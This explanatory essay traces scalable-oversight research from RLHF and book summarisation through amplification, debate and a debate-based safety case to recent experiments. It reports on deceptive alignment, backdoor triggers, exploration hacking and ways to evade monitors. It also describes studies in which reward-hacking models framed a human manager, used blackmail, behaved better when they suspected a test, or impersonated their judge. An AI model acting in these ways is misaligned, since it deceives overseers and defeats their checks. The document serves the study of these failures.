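The team also couldn't afford to test whether having labellers write good examples for the model to imitate would have worked just as well. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, later ran that test on short passages from books. A model trained on 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 examples. With twice as much data, the mixture was clearly better. Each comparison also took about a third as long to collect as an example.

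### Optimising a reward model too hard

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could trust their reward model. They trained several models against an early version of it, using penalties of different strengths to limit the optimisation, and asked labellers to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse even as the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. A heavily optimised summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to try gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

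Measuring this effect precisely would take a huge number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the labellers with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score.

One way to optimise is to have a language model write *n* answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. The true score then follows

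$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is the distance from the original model, defined as the square root of the average log-ratio in the penalty formula. Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty. The true score rises at first, peaks when *d* reaches α/2β, and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with β log *d* in place of β*d*.

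Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved true scores. The penalty for drifting did not measurably help in these experiments. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much extra data helps. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

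$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is how far training may move the model, measured by *d*². If *K* isn't the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so a thousand times as much data buys only about 41% more improvement. Letting the model move much further than the data supports risks over-optimisation.

The rise and fall in these experiments resembles the graph on Askell's slides, but that graph was about people misjudging an AI's work. Both studies treat the labeller's judgment as correct and measure how well a reward model imitates it. A reward model that had learned perfectly from the 2019 labels would still have rewarded copying.

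### Summarising a book without reading it

To address labellers' errors, the team wanted models to help people judge. It chose book summarisation, a task that people can judge only slowly. Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it. With the labour that produced about 100,000 labels for the book study, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books.

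A program cut each book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of about a dozen summaries, and continued until there was one summary of the whole book. According to *OpenAI Summarizing Books* in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* became 72 summaries totalling 5,809 words, then seven totalling 692, and finally one of 116.

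Labellers supervised individual steps by writing example summaries and choosing between pairs that the model had written. For the higher steps, they read the model's summaries of the underlying passages, so they could judge a summary of a long stretch of the book after a few minutes' reading.

OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) called this the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques. It came out after Christiano had left, though he had helped manage the project, and it is the closest the team got to carrying out its plan on a real task. The steps match those of amplification only in part:

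| Iterated amplification | The book study |
|---|---|
| The system draws a question | The system picks one summarising task from a book's tree |
| A person chooses subquestions | A fixed program cuts up the text |
| The current model answers them | The best available model summarises the pieces |
| The person combines the answers | A labeller writes a summary of those summaries, or picks the better of two by the model |
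| The model learns to answer the original question directly | The model learns to summarise the summaries, but never the whole book at once |

The fixed program did not test whether people or models can learn to split up a hard task, because any long text can be cut into consecutive pieces. Wu and colleagues left open how many real tasks can be split this way. They also trained the model on the lowest level first and moved up once its summaries looked good enough, whereas amplification trains on questions of every size.

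Leaving out distillation was the bigger departure, because amplification needs it to take on larger questions. The book model could read only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time and the books averaged over 100,000 words, so it had to work through the whole tree again for every new book.

The labelling also had a weakness, because labellers compared each summary only with the text directly below it. If the model misunderstood a passage, a higher summary that repeated the mistake could still earn a good rating. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to use the lower summaries as an aid and go back to the book when something seemed wrong. They chose the simpler arrangement because the model could read only a short stretch of text at a time and the alternative meant more work for everyone.

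### How good were the summaries?

The researchers tested the models on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's out of 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. OpenAI described a 6 as similar to the average human summary. On average, the model's summaries scored much lower than the human ones.

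The model's summaries often read like lists of events and left out important things. Its best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentioned health-care reform and the raid on Osama bin Laden, but not Obama's childhood, marriage or early career. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A resentment that builds up through many small details could also disappear, since no single detail is important enough to include in a chapter summary. Ought's film-review judges had run into both problems, and better labels for each step would not necessarily solve either.

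Training on the upper levels of the tree was disappointing. A model trained on only the first dozen or so passages of each book, plus the one summary that combined them, did about as well as a model trained on the whole tree. The last large model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not explain why. They found that labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. The training signal can therefore weaken towards the top of the tree, where people depend most on the model's help.

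The study shows that people can usefully supervise a model's work on a text they haven't read, and that each judgment can take less than a fiftieth of the time it would take if they read the text first. But people can read a whole book, even if slowly, so the researchers could check how good the summaries were. The study made progress on the 2016 problem of how much time human supervision takes, but it was only practice for supervising tasks that nobody can judge.

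### What became standard practice

The team's simpler method spread quickly, and by 2022 it was known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to the whole range of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts, and the researchers trained a reward model and then the language model as before.

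Labellers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer was supposed to rely only on a text in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3. InstructGPT lost some ability on standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data. For work that people can judge, RLHF came close to what Christiano had wanted, which was a way to align models with little extra computing power or loss of ability.

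The labellers' instructions still shaped the model in unintended ways. For example, InstructGPT said there was no way to accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward humility. They also generally told labellers to skip questions that needed expertise they lacked, so the training data left out the kind of question that scalable oversight is mainly meant to address.

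In 2026, Aouad and colleagues described learning a model of users' preferences, explicitly or implicitly, as a typical part of training a language model. It is uncertain how much credit the Reflection team deserves for this. Christiano later defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and in the comments he said that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good anyway.

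The rest of the plan stayed at the research stage. Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF an important building block for amplification and debate, but acknowledged that they did not directly face the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. InstructGPT's labellers judged whole answers, without a debate or a tree of subquestions to help them. In the same comments, Christiano said the most compelling argument against the early work's impact was that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF "didn't work that well for GPT-3".

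## What did the framing leave out?

Amplification, debate and training on human feedback are all ways of rewarding the right behaviour. But even a model trained with a perfect reward could end up pursuing something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) therefore divided alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means that the training objective rewards what people want. Inner alignment means that the trained model pursues that objective rather than another goal that happened to score well in training. Nearly everything the Reflection team published was about outer alignment.

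### The same reward for two goals

Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the gap with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. That reward exactly matches what the designers want, but every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things take the same routes and earn the same rewards, so training doesn't favor either. They behave differently only in a maze with, say, a blue door and a red chair, where the agent that learned to look for red goes to the chair as skilfully as it used to go to doors.

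The boat that circled the lagoon had a reward that didn't match what its designers wanted, and the robot hand fooled its evaluators, but in the maze every score was correct. A debate about whether the agent had reached a door would have ended with the right verdict every time, and the agent could still have learned to look for red instead of doors. Adding blue doors to the training mazes would have exposed the difference, but someone would first have had to realise that colour mattered.

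The worry is greatest when the model is itself an optimiser, meaning it searches through possible plans for ones that score well on an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", because another optimiser, the training algorithm, produced it. A bottle cap, by contrast, keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. Whether a model is more like the cap or the designer depends on its internal workings, which its answers alone may not reveal.

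It is easy to see when a maze agent has the wrong goal, but a deceptively aligned model would be much harder to catch. It would have learned enough about the training objective to pursue it as a means to some other end, such as avoiding being changed by further training. It would earn high rewards in training, so its good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what it would do later.

In 2019 this was an argument supported by toy examples and a comparison with evolution. Hubinger and colleagues did not expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny. They wrote that very little was understood about when training produces optimisers, and that it might be possible to prevent them from arising at all.

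### What amplification and debate need besides a good signal

The following year, Hubinger (2020) compared proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* by asking the same four questions about each. Two were about outer and inner alignment, and the others were whether developers could afford the training and whether the result would be useful enough to replace less safe systems. He wrote that most of the existing literature had concentrated on outer alignment "at the expense of inner alignment", so he combined each training method with some way of checking the model it produced. He warned that the methods' inventors might not endorse his versions.

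For amplification, he added regular inspections. Each time the training target changes, a person working with copies of the previous model examines the new one, using interpretability tools and inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. The inspections have to be frequent enough to catch deception when it starts, because a model that is already deceptive may hide the evidence. The inspectors are at least as capable as the system that the new model learned to imitate. But amplification is practical only if the new model finds a more compact way of doing the same work, and this could make it more capable than its inspectors. It may also be easier for a model to hide a bad motive than for inspectors to find it.

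Hubinger suggested that inspectors might do better to look for a simpler property, myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what the person and their assistants would say, and ignores the answer's consequences. It would have no reason to deceive anyone for a later benefit. Developers could also make passing the inspection part of the training objective, which might prevent deception from developing, but the model could learn to pass without being myopic. He was more worried about the version of amplification that trains on approval, since a model rewarded for impressing the inspectors may also learn to hide things from them.

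For debate, he proposed giving both sides interpretability tools and letting a debater win by showing the judge evidence that its opponent is deceptive. Cross-examination would also let debaters inspect earlier copies of their opponent. One problem is that a debater sometimes has to defend an answer it doesn't believe, so a rule against deception would need to allow for that. Another is that debaters need examples of deceptive models to learn what to look for, so developers would have to create the kind of model they are trying to avoid.

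In his April 2019 slides, Irving had already called for "a hybrid of debate and interpretability". Because one model plays both sides, developers can let each side see the other's internal activity, but the judge can't see it. If one debater, Bob, says that the other, Alice, gave her answer only because she is trying to take over the world, the judge has only his word for it. Irving wanted Bob to be able to win the debate by pointing to the malicious thought itself.

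Interpretability researchers can examine parts of a network, but a system with human-level abilities would have too many thoughts for anyone to read. A debater with a reason to find the incriminating thoughts could tell the researchers where to look.

Many thoughts would also be hard to point to. In Irving's example, an image classifier raises its estimate that a photograph shows pole dancing because a woman is standing beside a punchbag, although she is obviously there to punch it. The inference might be statistically valid in its training data, but it is still objectionable. It comes from sums over many neurons and averages over many training examples, so no single thought is responsible. Irving concluded that debate might first need to be able to handle statistical arguments, and called the details of the hybrid "unclear for now".

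### Did the team overlook the problem or divide it up?

The team knew about the problem. Christiano considered unreliability in rare situations one of the main threats to his approach, and he wrote about it in February 2018, more than a year before the maze example.

He discussed three possible remedies. In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the model then trains on them. Verification means trying to prove that no input leads to bad behaviour. The third remedy was transparency, by which he meant interpretability.

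None of these methods was close to offering a guarantee. Christiano imagined that finding the *N*th way for a model to fail might take 2ᴺ seconds. The tenth would take 17 minutes and the thirtieth 34 years, so models would eventually fail in use in ways that no test had found. Verification needs a precise definition of bad behaviour, which nobody can write. If developers rely on transparency and keep retraining a model until they can no longer see anything wrong with it, they may remove only the failures they could understand.

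Christiano thought all three would be much more likely to work with the overseer he hoped amplification would provide, one significantly smarter than the model. On this view, scalable oversight would supply the overseer that inner alignment needs, which is a good reason to work on it first. It also means that if amplification fails, both scalable oversight and inner alignment are at risk.

In a 2019 talk, Christiano showed a diagram of the steps in making AI go well. It put inner alignment in a separate box and highlighted the boxes where he spent most of his time. A version of the talk, *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), ends with the distinction between outer and inner alignment. AI Impacts' *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* reports that he was more optimistic than MIRI about using verification and interpretability for inner alignment, and that seeing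 whether future systems became deceptive might change his mind.

The separate Clarity and Robustness subteams reflected a similar division. In his slides, Irving gave Robustness the question of what happens when training uses the right objective, which is close to a definition of inner alignment.

Some of the research on inner alignment even took place at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. Hubinger described it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which explains why rewarding good behaviour is not enough. Suppose a model misbehaves at random with some fixed probability, and that every value of this probability seems equally likely at the start. If it behaves well in *m* training cases, the chance that it will misbehave at least once in the next *n* cases is

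$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million training cases without a failure, the chance of a failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 cases and 50% over the next million. The guarantee is weak even under the favourable assumption that the model encounters the same mixture of situations in training and in use.

A deceptive model would look for differences between training and deployment. It might use the date, or misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, which no tester can supply but somebody might publish later. Christiano proposed letting the tester describe a situation without producing it, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer would then estimate how likely the model was to misbehave in that situation. This would require understanding the model's internals, so *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* argues that success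 depends heavily on interpretability tools.

The argument that the Reflection team neglected the risk of a model learning the wrong goal is based on what the team built and measured. The 2018 amplification experiment checked only whether answers were correct, and a model with the wrong goal could also pass that test. The debaters in the digit experiment had no learned goals. The experiments with people could show whether a set of rules rewards honesty, but not what a network would learn from the rewards. The language-model studies measured whether people liked the results. Christiano wrote in 2018 as "an outsider looking in" because he worked on none of the three remedies.

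The team therefore seems to have divided the labour but done little to combine the parts. Irving's hybrid was the obvious way to combine them, but it was never developed beyond a slide, and the 2020 split then ended most of OpenAI's interpretability research.

Some former collaborators later worked on the other half of alignment, avoiding catastrophes. Asked about the purpose of his newer research in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, who had led OpenAI's first study of human feedback on language models, credited Christiano with dividing alignment into two problems: overseeing models is difficult, and catastrophes must be avoided. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), which Shlegeris from the amplification paper co-wrote, addresses the second problem. In that project, people used a special tool to search for injuries that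 a filter on machine-written stories would miss, and the filter was trained on what they found.

### Would a perfect judge know what people value?

Another objection is that amplification and debate may not even solve outer alignment. Both replace "what people want" with the judgment of a particular person or group following a particular procedure. Irving raised this problem in his slides, where he asked, "Which humans?"

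Hubinger left the question open for both methods. The ideal version of amplification, an endless tree of people consulting each other, is only as good as the people in it and the instructions they follow. When training uses approval, the tree also contains models trained to win approval, which makes its behaviour much harder to predict. In debate, some positions may be harder to defend for reasons unrelated to whether they are true, perhaps because the argument for them has more parts. Even if the true position always won, judges who agreed on every fact could still want different things.

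Christiano replied in 2018 by proposing a more modest aim than the best possible behaviour. If a system predicts people's preferences and then searches for the plan that best satisfies the prediction, even a small error in the prediction can lead it to a plan people would hate. He hoped that a corrigible system, one that accepts correction and helps people keep control, could get some preferences wrong without causing a disaster, but he called this hope "highly speculative".

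*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* takes a narrower approach. It excludes questions that involve value judgments and considers debate only for empirical and conceptual questions in AI research, such as how a system should store the context it has already processed. This avoids the objection but leaves out much of what people might want advice on. The sketch also lists how far honest answers lead to good actions as an open problem. Together, the two replies make a fair case that a useful research assistant doesn't need a complete account of human values, but they don't show how debate could supply one.

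### What trained models have shown since

For years, researchers knew the gap between reward and goal mostly from theory and small examples. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding, such as sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because narrow training has broad, unintended effects.

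In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the result with four openly available models. They used programming problems with tests that a program could cheat, for example by exiting before the tests ran. The instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them, but cheating still earned reward. All four models learned to cheat in most training settings.

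The researchers then put the models in invented situations. In one, a trading assistant learns that its firm will expand the use of AI if one more human portfolio manager breaks the rules, and has a chance to fabricate a violation. In the prompted runs with the worst misbehaviour, the two Olmo models framed the manager in 18% to 27% of trials. When the smaller one learned about the cheats from synthetic documents instead of its instructions, it framed the manager in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another. But the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, hardly changed in the prompted experiments, and the models misbehaved much less in most of the other tests. Golechha and colleagues therefore described the effect as inconsistent.

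Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found it more reliably. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that cheating earned more reward than a correct solution. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end of training. They then combined ten measures of misbehaviour into one score, including the trading scenario and another in which a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system. The cheating runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Misbehaviour did not rise comparably in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and it also stayed low when the loopholes were closed during training.

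A better reward signal would therefore have prevented the broader misbehaviour in this experiment. That supports the Reflection team's priorities, since the flawed reward did more damage than the cheating alone would suggest. But preventing that damage required only working tests, which ordinary programmers can write. Debate or amplification would matter for this only on tasks where people can't tell whether a solution is a cheat.

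Other results from the same study are harder to explain by the quality of the signal. Jose and Stastny repeated the training but told the models that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The models received the same faulty rewards and still learned to cheat, but their scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. So what else the models learned depended on both the reward and what they had been told about cheating.

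The researchers then tried to teach the same idea in advance by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model described cheating favourably and kept to this view when challenged. After learning to cheat, though, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents. Some of the misbehaviour was present before the model learned to cheat, but the model still scored worse when the researchers excluded the test where that earlier misbehaviour had appeared. A model's stated views are evidently a poor guide to how later training will change it.

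Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from telling a model that cheating was acceptable, and on two of their tests, misbehaviour was highest with such instructions. Whether the remedy works may depend on the model or the details of training.

They also looked at whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. They took a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model that had learned to cheat, added one of 24 phrases to its instructions, and repeated the tests. Phrases suggesting a test reduced misbehaviour more than phrases asking the model to behave well. In the blackmail scenario, every response that included reasoning about being tested was well behaved. A comparison model that had not learned to cheat misbehaved slightly more when told about a test, by up to 1.9 percentage points. The researchers had little confidence in these effects because the samples were small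 and covered only two models.

If the pattern holds up, more accurate judging would not remove it. A judge can score only the behaviour that training brings out, and if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its good scores will be accurate. This model probably learned much of its misbehaviour from a faulty reward, so it isn't a clean example of a perfect signal producing the wrong goal. The cheating experiments aren't either, since their rewards were wrong from the start. They do show that training can instil tendencies nobody rewarded directly, which makes the maze example a more plausible warning about large models but doesn't confirm it.

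### Debate as part of a safety case

Irving returned to the missing half in 2025 with *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written with three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The paper sketches one for a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

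The AI works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question and let it run for perhaps 12 hours, in which it does one or two weeks' worth of human work and produces something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre. The argument that this is safe has four steps:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
2. A model that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
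3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the model is in use.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

None of these steps requires anyone to discover the model's true goal. The sketch assumes that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, and tries to limit how many there are. Training therefore continues during use, with debates about the model's answers and actions providing the reward. The resulting loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, is at most on the order of

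$$\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T$$

where *T* is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that any one decision can cost, *k* is the delay before retraining, and ε′ is the error rate that remains even when both debaters play well. With 100 times as many decisions, the first term grows only tenfold, because retraining corrects the model as it goes along. The second grows a hundredfold, because retraining can't correct mistakes that the debates don't catch. Both terms are small only if no single decision can do much damage.

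The last step depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. If a run involves 1,000 actions and one in 1,000 is bad, the model takes one bad action per run on average, which may be too few to falsify a paper convincingly. But a scheming model could stay within that average by taking ten bad actions in one run and none in the next nine. As noted in the sketch, the argument fails if separate runs can coordinate, and it relies on the resets to prevent this.

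To get from a good training signal to a safe system, the sketch needs all of the following assumptions:

| Assumption | What could go wrong without it | Support as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training finds nearly the best strategy for both debaters | Results about ideal play don't apply to the actual model | Weak, from simpler games that computers can solve efficiently |
| The model isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward | It keeps bad habits because training never sees the alternative | Early ideas only |
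| Debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments | False answers earn reward | A new protocol, then unpublished |
| Small errors in the parts of an argument don't change its conclusion | The protocol gives no answer to many useful questions | None offered |
| People judge the final claims without consistent bias | Debaters learn to exploit the bias | Trial debates could provide some |
| The model that stands in for human judges is faithful to them | It could misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the debaters | Tests might show that it is incapable of this |
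| Continued training keeps up with changes in use | The error rate rises after release | Follows from the set-up, if developers run it properly |
| A few errors can't cause serious harm | One bad decision is enough | Isolation, regular resets and repeated checks of each paper |

The second assumption takes over much of the role of inner alignment. A model that wanted to protect its goals could deliberately avoid trying certain arguments so that training never reinforced them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Irving and his co-authors preferred this problem to detecting scheming in general because it has a clear test, namely whether the model is passing up reward. They strongly expected solving it to require new methods for looking inside models, and called the lack of such methods a major gap.

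They also wrote that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques." *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the whole approach by comparing it with practice in industries that have used safety cases for decades. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have tended to write one after development to justify releasing the system. The debate sketch includes plans for continued training and checks during use, so this criticism only partly applies to it.

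Its restriction to low-stakes settings is a more serious limit. The authors thought the most dangerous superhuman systems probably wouldn't be low-stakes. When a single mistake can be catastrophic, retraining afterwards is too late, and developers would again need a guarantee that the model wasn't just behaving well during training. The authors hoped that early systems, working under careful restrictions, could help find such a guarantee.

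## Has the bet held up on today's models?

The Reflection team designed its methods for AI systems whose work people could no longer judge, though no language model at the time was close to that capable. By late 2026, researchers could test both the premise and the methods on strong models.

### Have models outgrown their judges?

AI models are approaching expert level in parts of physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in subjects ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and someone in a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and a computer, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46.

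Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then checked with the experts who had supplied the problems. In each case the expert's solution contained a subtle error, and once the expert corrected it, Astra's answer turned out to be right. If the original marks had been used as rewards in training, they would have penalised the model for correct answers. Other answer keys have similar faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert regrading exposed broken evaluations in leading physics benchmarks.

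This supports a weaker claim than the graph on Askell's slides, in which people's estimates diverge permanently from the truth at human level. The experts' first, unaided judgment failed, but they recognised the right answer once a conflicting one gave them a reason to look again, which is roughly how debate is supposed to work. But each expert was checking a problem from their own field. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, so a single judge could not have assessed most of them.

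The test also covers only a late stage of research. Someone first has to choose a question worth asking and turn it into one that can be answered. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are poor at this. When asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and they rarely switch to an easier question when the first proves too hard. The researchers could not quantify these impressions because there is no answer key for which problems are worth pursuing.

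### When a computer does the checking

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read nonstop at one line per second. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

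They could do this because people had to judge very little of the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the steps. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes another check, in which a second program went through all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on and found no errors.

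Mathematicians knew that the proof was right before they could explain it to one another in ordinary terms. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page working draft dated two days after the release, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions and proves none of them outright.

Such a check is better for training than any debate, because a proof checker checks every step and would catch the flaw in an obfuscated argument. In 2018, Christiano and Amodei had already set aside, as the easy case, tasks that a program can score. They were thinking of Go and sorted lists, but the tasks a program can score now include some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

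It does not include everything, and even where a check exists, some of the judging is left to people:

| Kind of work | What can supply the signal | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what they intend |
| Calculation | A known answer | Whether the known answer is right |
| Software | Tests | Whether the tests capture what the user wanted, and whether others can maintain the code |
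| Research plans, essays, advice | Nothing automatic | Nearly everything |

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an article from Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team, Brown-Cohen and Kenton call tasks with an automatic check "crisp" and the others "fuzzy". They point out that most tasks are at least partly fuzzy. For example, a coding agent can pass every test and still subvert what the user asked for, and the merits of a transit system can't be written as a theorem.

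Scalable oversight matters most for tasks without clear right answers, but researchers have tested debate almost entirely on tasks that have them, because otherwise they could not tell whether the judge had picked the right side.

### Debate experiments before 2026

The first tests after OpenAI's physics debates, which used hard questions from the QuALITY benchmark, were discouraging. In Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues' *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people read one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and did no better than without them. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Judges who saw only the text and selected quotations were right 75% of the time, compared with 72% for those who also read the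 arguments, a difference too small to mean much. These judges could not ask questions. They also had up to five minutes with the text itself, so they may not have needed the debaters.

The same year, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, including Dario Amodei, Askell and Olah, ran a simpler experiment at Anthropic for *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They let people chat with an unreliable language model while answering hard questions. With its help, people did substantially better than they or the model did alone.

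Debate's first clear success with people came at New York University, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Members of the university's debate team argued about a text that the judge could not see, except for short quotations the debaters chose. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who is assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference disappeared.

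By the following year, models argued well enough for debate to help judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of hidden text. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate between models, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. When the researchers selected the most persuasive of several arguments, judges of debates became more accurate and judges of consultancies became less accurate. Irving and colleagues had hoped for this pattern, in which extra skill helps the honest side more.

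But the judges in these studies couldn't see a text that the debaters could, so a debater could help just by quoting it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks, including mathematics, science and logic questions on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it gave judges little or no advantage over answering without help.

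Consultancy is a weak baseline because half the consultants are told to lie and nobody contradicts them. Some of debate's lead may also come from the judge hearing both sides, even if they don't answer each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to debate and also tested "double consultancy", which shows the judge one consultant for each answer. On hard questions, judges were right 65.7% of the time with debate, 62.0% with two consultants and 56.7% with one. Adding a second consultant, without any debate, therefore produced more than half of debate's gain over a single consultant.

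### Training against a critic

Nearly all these experiments measured whether a debate helps the judge, not the effect of training debaters on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained capable models this way at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human labellers of RLHF.

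They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. Nothing the judge saw or did changed its own parameters. The researchers had the correct answers, but in the main experiments they used them only to measure progress. They compared three sources of reward:

1. Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
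2. Bob, who is the same model with different instructions, reads Alice's solution and criticises it. The judge then decides.
3. A program compares Alice's answer with the correct one. This shows roughly how well training could go with a perfect signal.

The judge voted eight times on each solution, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. If she won six votes, she got 0.75 and Bob got 0.25.

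| Source of reward | Alice's best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Bob's critiques produced a modest gain, closing 2.1 of the 4.7 points (about 45%) between the judge and the perfect signal. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell as training went on, although her reward kept rising, just as the Reddit summaries had got worse when Stiennon and colleagues optimised them too hard. Alice had learned to slip remarks into her solutions that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because on a fuzzy task developers would have no answer key for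 deciding when to stop training.

Two simpler remedies failed. Asking Alice to set out her work in numbered steps lowered her accuracy. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions, much as OpenAI's labellers had compared clips of a robot, made reward hacking start sooner.

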